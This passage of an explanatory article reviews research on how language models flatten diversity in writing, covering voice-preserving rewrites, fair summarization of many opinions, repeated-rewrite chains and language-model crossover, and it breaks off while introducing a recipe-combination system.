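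Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice can also backfire. One writer described noticing that a stranger in an online chat had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and messaging them to ask whether they were okay. When Claude rewrote the story with this prompt, it added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers." It seems to have treated "voice" as a request for a more expressive narrator. Claude had only the story itself to show how this person writes, and the prompt still included a request for improvements.

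People can also do the final edit themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised AI-written drafts toward their own style. Their edits made the texts considerably more varied, but still less varied than text people had written alone. Each revised text still resembled other participants' revised texts more than its editor's own unaided writing. Participants made individual changes, but they tended to leave the same features of the AI's style in place.

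### Training a model on one author

A stronger remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of chosen texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes training a separate version of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. The researchers paired passages from the books with descriptions of their content, and trained each model to produce a passage from its description. This is close to rewriting, since the model learns to express given content in one person's style.

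*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) suggests that a language model can reproduce a niche style if its training rewards it for doing so. Readers with graduate training in creative writing compared imitations of well-known authors. They preferred a human writer's imitation of Junot Díaz to an ordinary model's, which they found full of clichés and lacking his mixture of Spanish, English and slang. After fine-tuning on all of Díaz's work, the model used this mixture well enough that they preferred its version.

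These experiments tested new passages rather than revisions of an author's drafts, so they don't show whether fine-tuned models would edit faithfully. Most people also haven't published several books for a model to learn from. A model trained on Díaz would presumably pull anyone else's draft toward Díaz's style, so protecting a varied group of writers this way would require a separate version of the model for each.

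## Merging many texts into one

A model that merges many texts has to select which points to include, decide how much weight to give each, group the texts that make the same point, and phrase the result within a length limit. It doesn't do these tasks in sequence, since it writes the summary word by word, but a reader who knows the sources can often tell from the summary which task it did badly.

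Suppose a council asks 100 residents whether it should close the high street to cars. Eighty support the plan because the street would be safer and quieter. The other 20 oppose it, 12 because vans couldn't deliver to the shops and eight because people who can't walk far couldn't reach them. The table shows four summaries that a model might write.

| Summary | What happens to the objections |
|---|---|
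| Residents want the street closed to make it safer and quieter. | They disappear |
| Residents support closing the street as long as everyone can still reach the shops. | They become a condition for support |
| Most residents want the street closed to make it safer and quieter, but some disagree. | They lose their reasons |
| About 80% of residents want the street closed to make it safer and quieter. About 20% oppose this because it would stop deliveries and shut out people who can't walk far. | They appear as a minority view |

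A model that selects only the most common points will drop the objections. If it instead softens them into a condition, it has more likely grouped the comments wrongly. Some of the 80 supporters may have asked for disabled parking nearby, and a model that groups comments by topic could put these requests and the objections together under "access". The summary then describes a compromise that none of the 20 opponents proposed.

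Reasons tend to get lost in the phrasing when space is short. If a 50-word summary divides its space in proportion to the number of people who hold each view, the opponents get ten words, and the eight who are worried about walking get four. If explaining their reason takes ten words, the summary has to be at least 125 words long to give them enough space.

The last summary in the table rightly gives the objections less prominence than the support, because fewer people raised them. A summary can also give objections too much prominence. "Residents are divided over the plan" would make the opponents sound as numerous as the supporters.

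### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models under-represent minority viewpoints. It introduced a data set called DeliberationBank, which includes 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees and how AI has changed people's lives.

Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and rated one summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these answers to predict people's ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 models.

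The models' overall scores were close together, from 0.550 for the smallest version of Qwen3 to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input increased from ten to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether US tariffs would have a positive or negative effect, and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways:

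- **Self-report:** They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes.
- **Outlier detection:** They converted each opinion into an embedding and looked for opinions with few close neighbours. For tariffs, they searched separately among positive, negative and neutral opinions, and took the most unusual 10% of each. For AI, they searched within eight clusters of opinions on similar topics.

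The table shows how much lower the minority's average score for representation was.

| Definition of minority | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Outlier detection | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the five-point scale people used, so these gaps range from about a sixth to two-thirds of a point. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was no more than 0.002. They also applied outlier detection to all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036.

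The two definitions picked out mostly different people, overlapping by less than 10%. One self-described minority member said they were unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, as many others did. One outlier argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The researchers searched for outliers within each side of the tariff debate, so the outlier method finds people with unusual reasons, whichever side they are on. Neither definition would simply pick out the 20 residents who oppose closing the high street.

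A gap in these scores doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is unfair. The raters judged how well a summary reflected their own perspective, so someone with a rare view may give a low rating both to a summary that omits it and to one that briefly but accurately reports it as rare.

The judge also has limits. Its representation scores correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings on the original ten topics, but at only 0.20 on two new ones, school phone bans and flexible working. On the original topics, it still did better than general-purpose models, the best of which had an average correlation of about 0.20. Random errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of scores, but if the judge tends to mark down unusually worded opinions, this would look just like under-representation. The test with random opinions doesn't rule this out, since most of those opinions were ordinary.

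The paper's appendix reports a test of two models, with 500 and 1,000 comments, in which representation didn't consistently rise or fall with a comment's position in the list. The introduction nevertheless lists order bias among the models' weaknesses.

### Equal space or proportional space

Researchers were studying whether summaries reflect the balance of their sources before today's models existed. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) compared the sentiment of film review summaries with the critics' overall sentiment. They also checked whether summaries of clinical trials correctly indicated whether the treatment seemed to work, on balance. Aghaebe and colleagues cite this study when they warn that summarizers can drift toward a false consensus.

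Averaging suits estimates of a bridge's length and results from trials of the same drug, but it can hide disagreement between film critics.

A fair share of a summary also has more than one definition. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, worked with product reviews and two collections of tweets. One of their measures, equal coverage, estimates how likely each source is to support each sentence of the summary and averages these probabilities for each source. It then calculates how far each group of sources, such as positive or negative reviews, is from the average for all sources, so a perfect score is 0.

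Suppose a summary of the high street comments has four sentences for the plan and one against it, and each comment supports only the sentences on its own side. The 80 supporters' comments then average 0.8 and the 20 opponents' comments average 0.2, so the average over all 100 comments is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two groups differ from this by 0.12 and 0.48, which gives a score of (0.12 + 0.48)/2 = 0.30. A summary with equal numbers of sentences for each side would score 0. Equal coverage can therefore penalize a summary for dividing its space in proportion to people's views.

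Li and colleagues' other measure, coverage parity, combines many summaries before comparing the groups. If a system exaggerates complaints about one product and plays down complaints about another by the same amount, the errors cancel and it gets a perfect score.

To make models fairer, Li and colleagues generated three summaries of each set of sources. One used the full set, one left out some sources from the group the first summary had covered best, and one left out some from the group it had covered worst. They trained the model to prefer the fairest of the three to the least fair, giving more weight to examples that corrected its general lean. In three models, this improved coverage parity, which measures a system's overall lean, by 62–73%, but improved equal coverage, which measures the balance of each summary, by only 12–21%. People who compared 30 pairs of summaries judged this method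 fairer in 18 cases and standard preference training fairer in nine. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested political balance in news summaries. They collected articles about 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and had 13 open-weight models summarize them. They used five measures:

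- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- how equally the summary represents left, centre and right
- how closely the summary's political mix matches that of the articles
- how many of the people, places and organizations in the articles the summary mentions
- whether the summary's tone toward the main ones matches that of the articles

No family of models did best on everything, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest in the same family. The order of the articles had no significant effect, as in DeliberationBank.

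In one test, the researchers gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. The centre's share fell from 33% in the input to 4–22% in the summaries. If the models had averaged their sources' political positions, we would expect mostly centrist summaries. The models also leaned in different directions. The largest Gemma 3 model's summaries were 66% right-leaning, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model's were 54% left-leaning.

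This is evidence against simple averaging, but the result depends on the program that labelled the summaries. The articles' labels came from ratings of their publishers, so the two sets of labels aren't directly comparable. If the program rarely labels any text as centrist, it would undercount centrist content even in a balanced summary. Running it on the original articles would show how much of the apparent shortage of centrist content comes from the program.

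Asking the models to be fair had mixed results. Step-by-step instructions to include several viewpoints gave the most consistent improvement. But in all three model families, instructions meant to reduce bias led the models to mention fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. None of the prompts did much to preserve the articles' tone toward them.

### Settling the verdict before writing

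Aghaebe and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't decide how to combine conflicting opinions while it is writing. Their method for film reviews, belief-level aggregation, has three steps:

1. A model reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the pacing and the performances.
2. A program considers every possible set of verdicts on those aspects. For each set, it counts the disagreements with each review and adds them up. It chooses the set with the smallest total, and averages the sets if several tie.
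3. A model turns each chosen verdict into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The second step chooses the verdicts with the smallest total disagreement. If each aspect can be judged separately, this gives the same result as a majority vote on each one, although the researchers present it as a compromise that avoids simple majority voting. In the high street example, 20 people disagree with "close it" and 80 disagree with "keep it open", so the program chooses "close it" and passes no record of the objections to the writing model.

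A different rule could minimize the largest disagreement with any one person. Either verdict would then completely contradict somebody's view, so the two would tie and their average would be "mixed". But the result would be "mixed" whether one person was opposed or 20 were. It would be simpler to give the writing model the number of people on each side.

Aghaebe and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they showed disagreement between critics. They compared their method, belief-level aggregation, with asking a model to fuse all the reviews directly. For the smallest Llama model, their method raised the score from 1.18 to 6.42, largely because the model wrote such poor summaries without it. Part of the rise may also come from films on which the majority view differs by aspect. If most critics liked the acting and most disliked the pacing, the summary will sound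 mixed even though it leaves out both minorities.

GPT-5 did worse with the new method, scoring 5.35 when it fused sentences based on the merged verdicts and 6.66 when it fused the reviews directly. The researchers read summaries of 50 films and noticed that GPT-5 explicitly separated majority and minority views when it worked from the reviews. Merging the verdicts first would have removed much of the information it needed to do this.

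The method also discards reasons at the start. "Negative about access" could describe the view of a shopkeeper worried about deliveries or a resident who uses a wheelchair, and later steps can't recover the difference. The method seems most useful for weaker models, and for questions where readers want a verdict on each aspect more than they want to know who disagreed and why.

### Letting people criticize the draft

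The people whose views a summary is supposed to represent can also check it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system built on this idea at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works with groups of about five:

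1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the best ones.
4. The group ranks these drafts, and everyone writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the group ranks those.

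The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were not professionals. They preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. In a separate test, groups ranked revisions based on their criticisms above statements from a version of the system that wasn't given the criticisms, so they didn't prefer the revisions only because they were later drafts.

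To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had on the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms, so the revision gave them somewhat more than their proportional share.

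When the minority's weight equals its share of the group, the statement lands at the group's average position. With supporters of the high street plan at 0 and opponents at 10, a 20% minority with a weight of 0.20 puts the statement at 2. A statement at 2 could be a compromise that nobody wanted or a fair account that mostly describes one view and partly describes the other, and the position score doesn't distinguish between the two. Outside readers found no significant difference between the system's statements and the mediators' in whether they included the minority view, but thought the system captured the majority view better.

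The process also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Across the experiments, the initial majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20–26%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. So a system can give dissenters extra weight in its text and still reduce their number. This may simply be successful persuasion, but preserving a record of the original disagreement requires keeping the original comments.

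It isn't clear how to use the system with 100 people. If the council divides its residents into 20 random groups of five, about six groups will contain no opponents, and opponents will be the majority in about one. Someone then has to merge the 20 groups' statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could handle hundreds of opinions at once, but tested groups of no more than five.

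*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. An earlier system tried several rules, including one that counted everyone equally and one that considered only the person who liked a statement least. The essay also warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Someone with an unusual style could then have less say over the content of the statement, even under a rule meant to count everyone equally.

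### Returning several statements

Another solution is to choose several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats summarizing opinions as an election in which every statement that someone could write is a candidate. The aim is to choose a small set of statements that each represent an equal share of the people.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The procedure is:

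1. Look for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the set, and remove the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

In the high street example, the 80 supporters would get four statements and the 20 opponents would get one. The opponents are just numerous enough to avoid being combined with people who disagree with them, like the four dissenting comments that filled their own set in the earlier merging example.

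Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Under this condition, if at least 20 people would all rate some statement at, say, 5 or more, at least one of them must be matched with a statement they personally rate 5 or more. So if the 20 opponents all strongly favour a statement against the plan, the set must include one that at least one of them rates as highly.

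The guarantee doesn't protect smaller groups. If there were only 19 opponents, the last statement would have to suit them and one leftover supporter. The procedure looks for the statement whose lowest rating from these 20 people is as high as possible, which might be something vague about balancing everyone's needs. The eight residents worried about walking aren't guaranteed their own statement either. They share one with the 12 worried about deliveries, and it may not give both reasons.

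The proof also assumes that a model can always find the best statement and predict people's ratings perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o struggled to identify groups of people who would agree, so the researchers found the groups with a clustering program and had the model write the statements. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on opinions about abortion from 100 Americans. Three of the five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements. After the researchers matched 20 of these people to each statement, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

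But a simple prompt asking GPT-4o for five representative statements worked nearly as well, with 78 people giving one of the top two ratings. The researchers also checked each set for groups whose members would all have been better represented by a statement from the other set. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' set and nine for the simple prompt's, both fewer than the 20 needed to break the guarantee. This doesn't prove that either set satisfies the guarantee, because the researchers could only test statements that people had rated.

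Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method by replacing the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In their example, nine people share a view and one holds the opposite view. One short statement for each view would include everyone, but they point out that readers could find this "highly misleading" because the two views take up the same amount of space. Their rule would give the majority nine-tenths of the words, whereas a summary that split its space equally could get a perfect score on equal coverage. Designers of these systems have to choose which kind of fairness they want, since a summary usually can't satisfy both.

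They also showed that a model's errors weaken the guarantee. If the statements it finds attract only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of representation. When 100 people are divided into five equal shares, the threshold rises from 20 to 25, so the high street's opponents are no longer guaranteed representation.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and a set of suggestions for improving an American city. They checked how many alternative statements would break the guarantee by representing a large enough group better than the chosen statements did. With their method, 5–19% of the alternatives did so, compared with 13–65% when GPT-4o received everyone's comments in a single prompt. However, the ratings came from GPT-4o rather than the people who wrote the comments, using a different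 prompt from the one that had helped to choose the statements. The two prompts' ratings had a fairly low correlation, which makes the test more independent but also suggests that at least one of the prompts predicts people's preferences poorly.

### What each method costs

The table estimates what each method would require for the 100 residents, using the settings from the studies. The time for the Habermas Machine assumes 15 minutes per person, and the time for generative social choice assumes the 26 minutes that a typical participant in the abortion survey spent writing.

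| Method | Residents' time | Work for the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Writing a comment | 1 request | 1 summary |
| Belief-level aggregation | Writing a comment | About 108 requests, for seven aspects | 1 summary |
| Habermas Machine | About 25 hours in total | About 6,400 predicted preferences, for 32 drafts per group in each of two rounds | 20 statements, one per group |
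| Generative social choice | About 43 hours in total | About 35 drafts and 7,300 predicted ratings | 5 statements |

The last two methods are probably limited more by residents' time than by computing. Boehmer and colleagues' version avoids the long survey by working from ordinary comments, but it must infer people's preferences from much less information. Belief-level aggregation requires no extra work from residents, but someone has to choose the aspects in advance, and an objection that doesn't fit any of them won't be counted.

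Several statements also take longer to read than one, and a council that wants a single recommendation still has to choose between them. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on each other's statements as well as the model's. The organizers would accept the model's set only if none of the participants' statements broke the guarantee. This takes more of people's time, but it doesn't rely on a model to predict whether they feel represented.

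## Rewriting the same text again and again

People often ask a model to improve a draft more than once, and they may also use AI to polish a text that someone else has already polished with it. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each output becomes the next input. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study how memories change as people retell them.

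A chain of rewrites may move toward an attractor, a state that different starting texts approach. Rewriting doesn't change the model, unlike training models on one another's output.

### How much of a difference survives

Suppose each pass moves some feature of a text a fixed fraction k of the way toward a centre c. If the feature starts at x₀, its value after t passes is:

xₜ = c + (1 − k)ᵗ × (x₀ − c)

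If two stories have 0 and 8 contractions, and each pass moves them 20% of the way toward a centre of 2 (k = 0.2), then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the initial difference remains after five passes. The stories now have about 1.3 and 4.0 contractions, and the gap between them has shrunk from 8 to about 2.6. The variance of a whole collection would fall to about 11% of its original value. With k = 0.5, five passes would leave about 3% of the difference.

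The stories' average also falls, from 4 to about 2.7, because each story moves toward the centre, which is 2. Moving toward the same point makes the stories more alike, even though the model never combines them. In blending inheritance, by contrast, mixing parents halves the variance in each generation.

If each text had its own centre, such as a tidier version of itself, the texts would settle down without becoming more alike. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. They measured the share of the text that changed in each revision, and found that this formula fitted the average well:

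edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Here t is the number of earlier revisions. Apart from the constant 0.7%, each edit was about 40% as large as the one before, as the simple model predicts when k = 0.6. But all ten edits add up to only about 17% of the text, so each abstract settled near its own starting point and the abstracts must have remained largely distinct.

### The telephone game with language models

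Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested whether different texts move toward the same state. They gave six models 20 texts, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. The models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains of 50 passes for every combination of model, text and task, and measured each text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, difficulty and length.

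One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was a calm message ending a friendship because of the other person's behaviour. When the task was instead to write a new text inspired by the previous one, 50 rounds produced a short essay about forming genuine connections. When the task was to continue the previous text, the result after 50 rounds was a farewell to a dead friend, with the line "your spirit will forever be alive in our hearts".

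To estimate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If each further set of 50 passes follows the same line, with intercept I and slope s, the values approach I/(1 − s). This is the attractor's position, and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I = 0.3 and s = 0.25, the attractor is at 0.4 and has a strength of 0.75. A text that starts at 0.8 is at 0.5 after the first 50 passes.

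Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, with an estimated difference of 0.22 to 0.42. The researchers also told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Asking for larger changes led to stronger attraction for every property except length.

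However, an attractor of this kind doesn't prove that texts became more alike. By the same method, Galton's heights would have an attractor with a strength of one-third, even though the population's variance stayed the same. Perez and colleagues also plotted the spread of the values. Toxicity quickly narrowed to a peak near zero, but positivity kept much of its original spread when models rephrased the texts, so the evidence that rephrasing made texts converge in positivity is much weaker.

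The results of one pass also don't always predict the results of many. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one pass, but much more toxic after nine.

### Alternating between two wordings

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when a model paraphrases a sentence repeatedly, the wording usually alternates between two similar forms instead of moving further and further from the original. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times each. In one series of paraphrases, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one version, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

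Wang and colleagues measured this pattern by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average edit distance between versions two rounds apart

The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but the researchers compared every pair of rounds and found that odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones.

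The task helps to explain why the model alternates between two wordings. A paraphrase can't repeat the current wording, but it can return to the previous one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, it began to rotate among three forms.

Their procedure may also have encouraged repetition, because they generated ten candidates in each round and continued from the most likely one. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling with always choosing the most likely word. Without sampling, chains soon began to repeat. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

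With sampling, GPT-4o-mini's chains produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 passes and 104 to 163 in 500, depending on the source of the texts. About two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 passes, although they also kept returning to a small set of earlier ones.

These two studies measured variety within a chain of rewrites, so they don't show whether sentences by different writers became more alike. A sentence that alternates between two wordings may still express a rare view.

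### Repeated changes to programs

Some systems use language models to evolve computer programs. A model changes a program, a test selects the best versions, and the process repeats. If the programs become similar, either the model or the test could be the cause. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) removed the test and accepted every valid change for 300 steps.

The programs controlled an agent moving around a grid. The researchers ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains in which a conventional program replaced random parts of the code. They counted the different programs in each chain and the different "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but replace details such as "turn left" with a placeholder.

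Gemini's median chain had about ten skeletons, and 87% of its chains had fewer than 20. The researchers then ran 30 more chains for each of four instructions. The table gives the average results, with the random changes for comparison.

| Source of changes | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | About 270 | About 143 |
| Gemini: "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
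| Gemini: "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Gemini: "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini: "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Some of this convergence may come from the model following its instructions. A model asked for a small mutation can reasonably change "left" to "right" and leave the structure alone. But 300 small changes could still have added up to something new, and Gemini mostly returned to programs it had already written.

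Variety also depended on the model. Across seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least varied chain, with six programs and one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons. Turning on reasoning increased variety in both models that the researchers tested with and without it. They ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction, so small differences between models aren't reliable. The counts also don't show whether chains that started from different programs converged.

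### An average of the inputs or a preference of the model?

In an ordinary transmission chain, the model receives one text at a time, so it can't average the starting texts. If separate chains end up alike, the cause must be something they share, such as the model or the instruction. A researcher could check this by starting chains from pools of texts with different averages. If the chains all end in similar texts, and switching models changes what those texts are like, the result reflects the model's tendency to produce some outputs more than others.

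Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, describe a theorem that predicts this outcome. Imagine a chain of learners who each see some data, choose a hypothesis about where it came from, and generate new data for the next learner. Each learner chooses a hypothesis with a probability proportional to:

p(hypothesis) × p(data given hypothesis)

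The first factor is the learner's prior, which is how likely the learner thought the hypothesis was before seeing any data. If every learner has the same prior, the chain eventually produces hypotheses in the proportions given by that prior, whatever data it started with. This happens because the prior affects every step, and the original data enters only at the first.

Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in another 100. They used its answer as the chance of heads for the next ten flips, then asked again. The chance of heads started at 30%, 50% or 70%, but after 12 rounds most of GPT-4's estimates were close to 0% or 100%.

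That is far from the starting average of 50%, but it doesn't clearly reveal a preference, because a model that simply repeated the proportion it saw would also drift to an extreme by chance. After ten heads in a row, it would predict heads forever. Their chains about men's lifespans are better evidence. In each round, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live, and the next age was a random number between 1 and that prediction. If GPT-4 had repeated the age it was given, the ages would soon have fallen close to 1, but its predictions settled into a distribution resembling people's expectations.

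Repeated rewriting can also move stories toward content that was in none of the inputs. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) started with a story about a man named John whose cat had been playing with his missing key. People and GPT-4o agents chose stories from their neighbours in a network and elaborated on them over 25 rounds. In the AI-only network, words such as "celestial" appeared and persisted, while "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted to the end only in the human-only network. Averaging the inputs can't explain the shift toward outer space, because none of them mentioned it. But the experiment used one starting story and one model, so other stories might not drift the same way.

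Post-training can move an attractor. Perez and colleagues compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions' chains moved toward shorter, more difficult texts. The end point therefore isn't just the average of the base model's training text.

### What slows the convergence

The best instruction depends on which kind of variety someone wants to keep. Telling a model to stay close to the source helps preserve differences between writers, as in the telephone game. Asking it to explore can produce more forms within one chain, as it did with programs, but also gives it more freedom to depart from the source. Raising the temperature similarly tends to produce more new wordings, but it strengthened attraction when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts.

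Repeated translation can greatly change a text's meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one text, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the English version after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. A lower temperature and stricter instructions reduced such distortions.

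Switching between models is less reliable. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed Llama and Mistral, translations through French were slightly worse than with either model alone, and translations through Thai were between the two in quality. Wang and colleagues switched randomly among four models or four prompts, but the paraphrases still alternated between two forms. Prompting for more varied grammar worked better, reducing the periodicity score from 0.80 to 0.67.

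Fresh human input can help, depending on when it arrives. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Diversity, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt, was 0.53 when different people did every step and 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo did. The table shows the diversity of the final stories when people did one kind of step and the model did the rest.

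| Human role | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human revisions helped diversity most, partly because the model could not change the final one. Drafts written by people were about 0.18 more diverse than the AI-only drafts, but after two AI revisions the advantage was less than 0.1. The advantage of human plans fell less, from about 0.2 to 0.16. A person's choice of plot seems to survive AI revision better than their way of telling it.

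Repeated revision can make people's stories more alike too. Between the draft and the second revision, diversity fell by 0.11 in the all-human chains and rose by 0.02 in the all-AI chains. Li and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to changes in wording that didn't affect the plots.

In the network experiment, Shiiku and colleagues found that a half-human, half-AI network became more diverse over time and ended up more diverse than the human-only or AI-only network. The human-only network was the least diverse on average, the opposite of the result for separately planned stories. Everyone in the network started from John and his key, and people tended to keep them in the story, whereas the planners in the other experiment could each invent their own plot.

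## Recombining parts instead of blending them

When a model changes one text at a time, any new variety has to come from the model, and that variety can run out. Gemini, for example, mostly returned to programs it had already written, even though no test was used to select among them. Several sources give a model more material, but the result depends on whether it reuses parts of them whole or blends them.

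The simplest way to make a model recombine whole parts is to request it in the prompt. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a system that evolves predictive formulas. One of its prompts has the model keep one formula as the main structure and replace a section of it with a section of similar size from another formula. In *MeEvo* (2026), which describes a system that evolves problem-solving programs, the model also records which parent supplied each component. But it has to add at least one improvement that neither parent contains, so the result isn't purely a recombination.

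### Language model crossover

Systems that evolve programs or texts can create new candidates by crossover, which combines parts of two or more parents. Programmers usually have to design crossover rules for each kind of problem, since cutting two sentences in half and swapping the halves rarely produces good sentences. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, showed that a language model can do the job without such rules:

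1. A program picks several parent texts at random from a collection.
2. It lists them in a prompt, one after another.
3. A base model continues the pattern with new items.
4. The program treats each new item as a child and discards invalid ones, such as formulas it can't calculate.
5. It adds the children to the collection, scores the candidates, and keeps the best.
6. The process repeats with the new collection.

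In one experiment, the model evolved formulas to fit a data set. One prompt listed seven parents, including these three:

- sin(1.5x₁) × cos(0.5x₂)
- 1.5 × exp(x₁) + 5.0 × cos(x₁)
- sin(2.1x₁) × cos(0.9x₂) + 6.5

The model's first child was 1.5 × sin(2.1x₁) × cos(0.5x₂) × exp(x₁) + 5.5. It combines cos(0.5x₂) from the first of these parents, 1.5 and exp(x₁) from the second, and sin(2.1x₁) from the third. The model added the 5.5, which is in none of the seven parents.

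Meyerson and colleagues used strings of six binary digits, such as 011000, to test how the number of parents affects the results. As they added parents, the share of valid children approached 100%. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied a parent exactly. Only 64 such strings exist, so the best number of parents for longer texts could be quite different.

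They also evolved programs that build simulated robots, sorted the robots into niches by height, width and mass, and kept the one that travelled farthest in each niche. Using more parents, up to the maximum of three, generally filled more niches, possibly in part because the model wrote more programs that worked. When the researchers left out a helpful opening line at the end of the prompt, a single parent produced no working programs.

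In a third experiment, researchers made three gloomy quotations more positive, including Homer Simpson's advice never to try. They compared choosing parents at random with choosing parents similar to one another. Similar parents did significantly better for one quotation, but the difference was not significant for the other two.

Meyerson and colleagues point out that crossover alone does not maintain diversity. If the highest-scoring candidates are all alike, keeping only those will make the collection uniform, however well the combining step preserves differences.

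### Turning recipes into trees

A model can keep both of its sources whole and still produce the same kind of combination every time. Mizrahi, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Cooking Up Creativity*, asked GPT-4o to combine muffins with an orange salad. It invariably suggested baking muffins, making a salad and serving them together. The researchers call results like this "shallow merges", and built a system called DishCOVER to combine recipes more thoroughly:

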